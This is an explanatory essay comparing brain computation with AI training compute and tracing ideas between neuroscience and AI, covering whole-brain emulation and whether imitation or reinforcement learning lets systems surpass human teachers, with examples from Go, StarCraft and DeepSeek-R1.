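Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One method counts the signals that cross synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second on average, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for the effects of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

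Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. His estimate allows the machine to use any method, and he warned that the software might be very hard to create. NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used in AI since 2022, can do about 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak.

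A person who has lived for 10^9 seconds is nearly 32 years old. Multiplying the two numbers gives the computation that her brain has done in that time:

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 operations to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 5×10^26 for Grok 4, released in 2025. These are 20 and 500 times the lifetime figure.

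| What the computation covers | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| One brain for 10^9 seconds, at 10^15 a second | 10^24 |
| The same, at 10^13 to 10^17 a second | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Training GPT-4 | 2×10^25 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5×10^26 |
| Nervous systems over the whole of evolution, according to Ajeya Cotra | 10^41 |

If Carlsmith's central estimate is about right, a shortage of training operations does not explain why these models failed at things an ordinary adult finds easy. The explanation must involve something else, such as the learning method, the data, the lack of a body, or the structure a child is born with. But this conclusion depends on the estimate. If the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, a 32-year-old's brain has done more computation than it took to train GPT-4, though less than it took to train Grok 4. At 10^21 operations a second, it has done far more than either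 model's training required.

The comparison does not show that AGI was due as soon as training passed 10^24 operations, because two programs can perform the same number of operations on the same data and learn very different amounts. The calculation also leaves out everything that happened before birth. GPT-4's weights were random when training began, whereas hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a baby's brain.

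In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her reference points, or "anchors", was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. Another was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 operations. For others, she assumed a neural network that would do about as much computation per second as a brain and estimated how many examples it would need. For another, she set the number of adjustable weights by the size of the human genome.

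She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, and put most of the rest on the neural network anchors. That seems reasonable, because the lifetime figure would be right only if engineers could match what evolution built into the newborn brain with almost no extra computation, and the evolution figure only if they had to repeat evolution's whole search. The two figures differ by a factor of 10^17, so we can learn little from the brain alone about how much computation AGI would take.

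Shulman and Bostrom had estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution eight years earlier. They estimated that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons at any one time, mostly in insects. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, so simulating them all in real time would take 10^28 operations a second. Compressing a billion years of evolution into one year of computing raises this to 10^37. They gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44 for neuron models from the crudest to the most detailed, though the lower end is nearer 10^34 when calculated from their own inputs. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 operations a second.

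But an engineer wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution's search. Much of it produced immune systems and other traits unrelated to intelligence, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but found no good way to choose between these estimates. Training today's neural networks by gradually adjusting their weights is a shortcut of this kind, because each adjustment is based on information about which direction is an improvement, while mutation is not.

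### Methods that came from the brain

The artificial neural network is the most important idea AI has taken from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that many AI methods rely on the neuroscientific principle that a network stores information in the strengths of its connections. In 1958 the U.S. Navy presented an early neural network, the perceptron, which *The New York Times* called an "electronic brain". It read patterns of holes punched in cards, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

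Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, took more specific ideas from the visual system. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* lists several. Neighbouring parts of the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, which suggested convolution, the use of one small pattern detector at every position in an image. Some cells respond to an edge only in an exact place, while others tolerate a shift. The tolerant cells inspired max pooling, in which a network keeps the strongest response from each small area and discards its exact position. The visual system also processes a scene in stages, which encouraged engineers to use many layers.

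The method of training these networks came from calculus rather than neuroscience. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to calculate how each weight affects the loss, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar. The transformer, the design behind most language models, also came from outside neuroscience. Google researchers developed it in 2017 for machine translation. Its central operation is called "attention", but it is a weighted average, in which the network calculates how much each token should contribute to its representation of another.

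### Temporal differences and dopamine

Temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, is probably the best match between an algorithm and a brain signal. It addresses the problem of delayed rewards. A system that waits for the end of a chess game before learning anything will learn slowly. But if its estimate of winning falls from 70% to 40% after one move, it already has a reason to revise the 70%. The temporal-difference error expresses this change of mind:

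δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the learner's situation and s′ is the one that followed. V(s) is its estimate of the total future reward from s, r is the reward it received on the way to s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected. After each step the learner adds a small fraction of δ to V(s), so that its next prediction from the same situation will be more accurate.

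In the early 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. An unexpected drop made the neurons fire in a burst. If a light regularly came before the juice, the neurons began to fire in response to the light instead of the juice. When the light came on but no juice followed, the neurons fired below their usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

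The formula gives the same results if the juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. Before learning, all predictions are 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the light predicts a reward of 1. Its unexpected appearance gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, the juice that follows gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and missing juice gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In 1996, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski proposed this interpretation, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague presented it in *Science* the next year.

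The algorithm came first. Richard Sutton had published his main paper on temporal-difference learning in 1988, and Arthur Samuel had used a similar idea in a program that played checkers in the 1950s. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' models of how animals learn to associate events, but those models described behaviour, and the two researchers knew nothing about a dopamine signal of this kind. AI therefore helped neuroscientists understand the brain, after AI researchers had borrowed from psychology.

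In 2017 researchers at DeepMind developed a version of reinforcement learning that predicts the whole range of possible rewards instead of their average. Three years later Will Dabney and colleagues found evidence in mice that the signals of different dopamine neurons reflect different reward predictions, some above average and others below, as such a method would require. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) offered a competing account of dopamine. They argued from experiments on mice that it helps the animal look back from a reward to find its likely cause, and that temporal-difference models failed to predict several of their results.

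Other ideas also passed from engineering into the study of the mind. The blog essay *The promise of NeuroAI* describes how engineers refined the Kalman filter for spacecraft navigation around 1960. The filter estimates a vehicle's position by combining a prediction with noisy measurements, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. In 1995 cognitive scientists at MIT reported that it could predict how people performed a task involving sensing and movement. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* traces global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from the 1980s, back to an image-recognition system that the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed in the 1950s.

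In these cases, engineers arrived at something brain-like before anyone had found it in the brain. That is evidence for convergence, but poor evidence that studying the brain is the quickest way to a good algorithm.

### The case for neuroscience-led AI

Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, wrote *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) with Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. They argued that the brain can help AI researchers by suggesting new algorithms and by supporting existing ones, because a method that the brain turns out to use is probably a good candidate for part of a general system. They were interested in the brain's procedures and goals, and did not think engineers had to reproduce its physical details.

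One example Hassabis and his co-authors gave was experience replay, which DeepMind used in a program that learned to play Atari video games. The program stored its past moves and their results and repeatedly trained on random selections from them, so that it did not learn only from what had just happened. They connected this to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that replays recent experiences during rest and sleep. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay in 1992, two years before the best-known report of such replay in sleeping rats. The link to the brain is clearer in another example, elastic weight consolidation, which lets a program learn new tasks without forgetting old ones by slowing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Its designers modelled it on the way the brain appears to protect important synapses.

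In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors, including Yann LeCun, argued more broadly that AI was weakest at abilities people share with other animals, such as moving through an unfamiliar place or adapting to changed conditions. Their explanation, as in Moravec's paradox, was that these abilities had evolved over a very long time, some 500 million years. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to behave as competently as the real one, for example by building a dam as well as a beaver does. They expected that a machine with an animal's basic skills would need comparatively little more to reach human intelligence.

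Language models have since made this order of development look less necessary. They write programs and solve research-level mathematics problems, although nobody first gave them a beaver's skills. AGI may still need such skills if its definition includes physical tasks. Energy use is a stronger argument for studying brains. Zador and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses less than 6 megawatt-hours in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years.

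Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, is more sceptical, writing in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* that attempts to build directly on knowledge of the brain have generally not been the most effective approach. He gives much of the explanation in *What cognitive science can learn from AI*. Cognitive scientists usually study one narrow task at a time, because simple experiments are easier to interpret. A model that explains people's behaviour on such a task may not work on anything larger. Worse, a researcher who believes that the mind uses logic will tend to design a logic problem, and a logical model will do well on it.

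Lampinen's other reason is that a system that learns from more varied experience may learn something different in kind. In an experiment led by Felix Hill, artificial agents learned the same phrases in different settings and then had to understand new combinations of the words. Agents that learned in an interactive three-dimensional world got every new combination right, much better than those that learned only from still images. A researcher who had studied only the agents trained on still images might have concluded that the network needed a special mechanism for combining words, when it needed better experience. Lampinen's argument resembles Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation tend to overtake built-in human knowledge, but Lampinen emphasizes the range of the data more.

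A reader of Lampinen's post replied that people bring a lifetime of varied experience to even the narrowest experiment, so a simple test can reveal the solution that this experience produced. This is a good reason to study people with simple experiments, but an engineer also needs to know whether the same solution would help a machine with different data and hardware.

Lampinen finds the methods of cognitive science more useful than its discoveries about the brain. An example is his colleague Stephanie Chan's work on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had trained the models specifically to do this. Chan suspected that the ability came from two properties of language, that most words are rare and that a rare word that appears once in a document is likely to appear there again. She trained networks from scratch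 on artificial data in which she could vary both properties, and found that together they were enough to produce the ability. There are too many rare items to memorize, so a network does better by learning from what has just appeared. Chan drew on knowledge about human language and the kind of controlled experiment that psychologists design, without copying any part of the brain.

Lampinen does borrow from people at a higher level. Because explanations are important in human learning, he and his colleagues tested whether explanations would also help artificial agents learn tasks that were very hard to learn from rewards alone. Agents that also learned to predict explanations succeeded, while true statements that were irrelevant to the situation gave no such benefit. This suggests that it may be easier to give a machine what people learn from than the mechanism they learn with.

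### Copying a whole brain

Whole-brain emulation would copy everything that matters in the brain, so researchers would not have to decide which ideas to borrow from it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation need only produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

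To model a brain, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, sometimes switching particular neurons on or off with light to see what they affect. They then preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph these under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, programmers build a model with this wiring, use some of the recordings to set its unknown quantities, and test it on the rest. They can also connect the model to a simulated body.

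*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls mapping a particular brain "scanning" and compares it to obtaining the weights of a neural network. Finding out how the parts behave is a separate problem. A wiring diagram doesn't specify how strongly a synapse acts or how a neuron responds to hormones and other chemical signals, and ordinary electron microscopy provides little of this information.

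Scanning the brain's wiring has advanced faster than recording its activity. The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, cost an estimated $16,500 for each of its roughly 300 neurons, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the complete connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its legs, has about 166,700 neurons. But nobody has recorded at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, precisely enough to follow each cell. The best results cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses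 with which most neurons signal.

Researchers can still learn a good deal from the wiring alone. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the connectome to build a model of the whole adult fly brain, with very simple neurons that leave out differences in cell shape and much of the chemistry. The model could predict which neurons respond to particular sensations, and it identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming.

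In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for food, apparently under the control of this model. The Decoder covered the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and Eon's chief executive announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The critical essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons in Shiu's model. Eon's program then read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". Ready-made controllers for walking and grooming moved the body. A real fly uses some 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord for that work, and the model contained none of them. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty and eat when it found sugar would have produced much the same video.

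In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that lifelike movement can be misleading. They connected a model of a worm's 302-neuron nervous system to a simulated fly body, randomly linking 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to imitate recordings of real flies, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The combination walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and nobody could learn anything about either animal from the model. The worm's connections stayed fixed, so all the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that randomly connected neurons could have replaced the worm's. Realistic behaviour therefore can't establish that a model is an emulation. The model also has to match activity inside the brain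 and respond correctly when researchers interfere with it.

The release of the male fly's connectome led to more demonstrations in late summer 2026, in which fly brains seemed to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code for several of them and found that most did not connect sensation to movement through the brain model. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said that it worked on a single piece of music and made little use of what the fly saw. Mineault, a neuroscientist, wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, had already responded to Eon's claim by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

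Human brains are far larger, with about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece mapped at the level of synapses is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), a later edition of the emulation report, estimates that running a human-scale model would take about 10^19 operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That rate of operations is 10,000 times Carlsmith's figure for matching the brain's abilities. Part of the difference may arise because an emulation has to reproduce what each neuron does, even where a simpler calculation would give the same result. Ten thousand H100 chips could in principle supply the operations, but they would have slightly too little memory, and moving signals between them fast enough would be an even harder problem.

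The main obstacle to brain emulation is experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary projects a fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total below $100 billion. For a mouse, which has 70 million neurons, a 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that correcting errors alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the work could take 17 years. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the emulation report, now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. He explains in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size and use ordinary light microscopes, label neurons in distinct colours with protein "barcodes", and leave much of the checking to AI.

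A complete map would still not be a working brain. Schons nonetheless finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. A working emulation would have human abilities even if nobody understood how the brain produces them. Schons originally hoped that emulation would make advanced AI safer by giving it human values. He has become less certain of that because AI is developing so quickly, and now sees emulation as a way to discover nature's solutions so that engineers can use them elsewhere.

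## Learning from human behaviour and learning without it

Nobody can yet collect the data needed to copy a human brain, but data about human behaviour is plentiful. People have written trillions of words and recorded millions of games, and a network can learn to continue such records without any model of the brains that produced them. All the leading language models are first trained this way. Other programs have learned difficult games by practice alone, and some became stronger than programs trained on human games. A general system may need human examples, or it may eventually do better without them.

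### Two objectives

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning can train the same network. They differ in the number that training tries to improve. Let s be a situation, such as a chess position or the text so far, and let a be the next move or word. The network, with weights θ, gives a the probability p(a | s). Imitation learning minimises

L(θ) = −E[log p(a | s)],

where E is an average over situations and the actions that people took in them. This is the pretraining loss for language models, and it works equally well for games.

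Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward. For a language model that answers questions, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write this as

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

where x is a question, y is an answer, and r is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Here the average covers answers that the network itself produces.

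Suppose that in some chess position 70% of players capture a pawn, which loses, and 30% retreat, which wins. L is lowest when the network gives the two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so a perfect imitator wins 30% of the time. J is highest when the network always retreats. Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, can teach the network which move wins, but only after the network has tried the retreat. With two possible moves, the network tries it almost at once, but if the reward depends on thousands of moves in the right order, the network may never produce that sequence.

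### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), early versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs and then improved by playing against themselves. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

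The following year Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, which learned in the same way, by search and self-play without human games. Its network gives each move a probability p and produces a forecast v of the result. The program then runs 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has not explored much. The share of simulations each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p. When the game ends, z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training lowers

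(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term improves the forecast. The second is the imitation loss again, except that the network now imitates the search instead of a person. AlphaGo Zero is therefore an imitator too, but of a slightly stronger version of itself. A better network makes the search stronger, so there is always something better to imitate.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it played that version 100 times and won every game. It used 4 of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

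Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, getting 54.3% right against 49.0%. It also played better at first, but within 24 hours the self-taught network was beating it. As with the chess engines that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested, the stronger player was not the better predictor of human moves.

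The comparison is slightly biased against human data, because the human-trained network had learned from amateurs. A comparison with AlphaGo Master is more demanding. Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used human games and features chosen by people, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Human examples were therefore unnecessary in Go, and they may have limited the program that used them.

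A program that had never seen a human game still did not play completely differently from people. It chose the same move as professionals about half the time, on a board with 361 points, and a larger version did so slightly more often (51.3%). It found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Because the program had no human play to copy, this is some of the cleanest evidence for convergence in behaviour. But the convergence was partial, and the rules of the game do much to determine what good play looks like.

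In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus disputed the claim that AlphaGo Zero had used no human knowledge, pointing out that programmers had built in the tree search, the rules, and a representation suited to the game. DeepMind later removed one of these aids. MuZero (2020) learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the rules to simulate them, and matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. It still used a tree search that people had designed. Marcus is right that the programs didn't start from nothing, but a built-in search method is a very different kind of human contribution from 100,000 games to imitate.

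Self-play can also leave weaknesses that the 100–0 score does not show. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. The adversary won by luring KataGo into a mistake about encircled groups of stones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, used the same trick to win 14 of 15 games against a top program. Self-play teaches a program to handle the positions that it and its copies reach, which may not include unusual positions that a person would handle easily.

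### StarCraft needed human games

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar chose from about 10^26 possible actions at each step and had to take thousands of actions before it learned whether it had won. In 2019 Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explained in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why trial and error was not enough. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will win less often if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, so reinforcement learning discourages aircraft long before the program can learn to use them well.

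AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players. Reinforcement learning then raised it to Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of them. Human games continued to guide it during this second stage. It was penalized when its choices strayed too far from those of the imitation network, and in some games it was rewarded for following a strategy taken from a human recording. Ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches to paper to beat rock and then to scissors to beat paper. To counter this, AlphaStar trained in a league that included programs trained only to exploit its weaknesses.

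A smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, with shorter training and a single map, shows how much the recordings mattered. They rated the resulting players on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar without human games | 149 |
| The game's own "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| AlphaStar starting from human games, without further guidance from them | 1,020 |
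| AlphaStar with full use of human games | 1,540 |

DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (2019) says that without prior knowledge there was "almost no chance" of a system developing successful strategies in such a complex environment. That may be too strong, since OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the similarly complicated game Dota 2 in the same year without using any human games. But OpenAI Five still relied on human knowledge, because its designers rewarded it for intermediate achievements such as earning gold and wrote rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy.

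AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because Go has only a few hundred possible moves at each turn, and because one of two random players still wins every game, so it could learn even from its first games. Human examples seem most useful when a beginner who acts at random would almost never earn a reward. Go is also competitive; in cooperative games, self-play can settle on conventions that no human teammate would understand.

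### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A language model with random weights produces strings of unrelated tokens, and could do so for a very long time without solving a single mathematical problem. Pretraining on human text enables it to answer some problems correctly.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose name recalls AlphaGo Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers took a pretrained model and skipped the usual next step of training it on solutions written by people. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. A simple program rewarded correct answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on test cases. The program also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in the right place, but did not assess the reasoning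 itself.

For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The training method compared each reward with the average for the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

It then made answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the reward for layout, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only if the model already gets some answers right.

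Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the first version of the paper). When the developers took its most common answer to each problem, the score reached 86.7%. The model began to write much longer solutions, check its work, and try other approaches, although no one had given it examples of this behaviour during this stage.

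DeepSeek's researchers argue that copying human reasoning limits a model, because people's written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them. Their later model, R1, gives this some support. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the developers collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. A version trained on these examples followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, but its AIME score fell to 59.0%, which the developers attribute to the small number of examples. After more reinforcement learning and further training, the finished R1 recovered to 79.8%.

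However, R1-Zero is not evidence that a model can learn to reason without human examples. Its base model had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges in an appendix that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore much worked-out reasoning. This enabled the model to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose from. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. The developers were impressed by an "aha moment" in which the model interrupted its own solution to reconsider it, but Zichen Liu and colleagues found later in 2025 that the pretrained model already did this before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero resembles AlphaStar more than AlphaGo Zero, because it first imitated people and then improved by practice.

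### New abilities or better use of old ones

If the pretrained model can already solve a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning might only make it do so more often. Yue and colleagues tested this by letting models try each problem many times. A model passes a problem "at k" if at least one of its k answers is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of passing in 256 tries.

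This measure can reverse the ranking of two models. Imagine a test with just two problems, A and B.

| Model | Success per try on A | Success per try on B | Average score, 1 try | Average score, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is more than four times as good at first but has lost the ability to solve B.

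Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models of 7 to 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning improved the models' results with one try per problem, but given tens or hundreds of tries, the original models did better on all the mathematics tests. On one test, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems in 128 tries than the trained one. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and 24 of those problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also found the pattern in programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

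Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, did enable models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. So in these experiments imitation added abilities, while reinforcement learning only improved existing ones, roughly the reverse of what happened in Go.

Later work supports part of this conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before a short period of reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 tries. But the study also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning. In May 2025, NVIDIA researchers had reported larger gains from prolonged training, including on some tasks where the original model failed at every attempt.

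Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do also depends on the type of task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that look up information over several steps, and found that the trained model's lead over the original grew as both got more tries. Most of the improvement came from using the retrieved information better rather than from searching for different things. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can also take a model beyond what the original could do.

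The distinction between adding an ability and selecting one is less sharp than the dispute suggests. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will produce the whole solution once in ten billion tries on average. If training raises each step to 90%, it will succeed 35% of the time. The solution was in a sense already in the model before training, but no one would ever have seen it. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo Zero's network contained a superhuman Go player before its first game, because even random play gives every legal move some probability. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem and reply that their original models succeed within a realistic number of tries, up to about a thousand. Their result is therefore best read as applying to particular models and fairly short training. It does show that, in those models, most of what looked like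 self-taught reasoning had come from human text.

### Can an imitator surpass its teachers?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence*, under simple assumptions, that a network that perfectly imitates people can't outperform the best of them. If several experts have each answered the same range of questions, a network trained on all their answers learns how often each answer occurs. If it then gives answers with the same frequencies, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

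But the network doesn't have to answer that way. Suppose five judges decide independently whether a defendant is guilty, and each is right 60% of the time. The probability that a majority is right is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

If five judges are each right 60% of the time and decide by majority vote, the group is right about 68% of the time. With 101 such judges, it would be right about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. But if each of the five judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The theorem also requires the judges to be independent, so five judges who all believe the same false witness are no better than one.

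Language models can take such a vote through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each option as often as its learned probabilities indicate. Lower temperatures make it pick the most likely option more often. If two moves have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the model picks the first 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Near zero, it always picks the move it predicts to be most common among people, even if no single player would have chosen the most common move every time.

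Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained networks only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, taken from a collection of about a billion Lichess games. The networks were given the moves as text, without a board, the rules, or any reward for winning. At a temperature near zero, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, no single blunder is the most common move.

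The 1500 network did not surpass its teachers. The researchers suggest this is because its data was less varied, and they did find less variety in the moves of higher-rated players. A 1000-rated player may be like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The 2000-rated player knows things that 1500-rated players don't, and combining their votes can't supply that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning, only of removing errors.

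An imitator can also outperform the people it imitates by combining their specialities. Suppose a hundred lawyers and a hundred doctors answer yes-or-no questions, half about law and half about medicine. Each person is always right in their own field and guesses in the other, so each scores about 75%. About three quarters of the answers to each question will be right, so a network that picks the most common answer will get almost everything right in both fields. Language models have broad knowledge partly for this reason. They are trained on a wider range of text than any person has read, although nearly everything they learn from it was already known to someone.

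Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a further argument in 2023. Writing a text can be much easier than predicting it. A person can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes from the product, a network would have to factor the number, which is far harder than multiplying. The pretraining loss therefore doesn't stop rewarding improvement when a network becomes as clever as the people it learns from. But a reward for an ability doesn't mean that training will find it, and no language model can factor very large numbers by reading them. (Iris van Rooij and colleagues doubt that training can even reach human-like cognition, on the grounds that learning it from data is computationally intractable.)

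Systems that imitate people can therefore surpass them, by being more reliable and knowing more than any one of their teachers. It is much less clear that imitation alone can take them beyond their teachers' combined knowledge. AlphaGo Zero went beyond what human players collectively knew by using search and practice. Its network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, and 5,185 with search.

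### The bitter lesson

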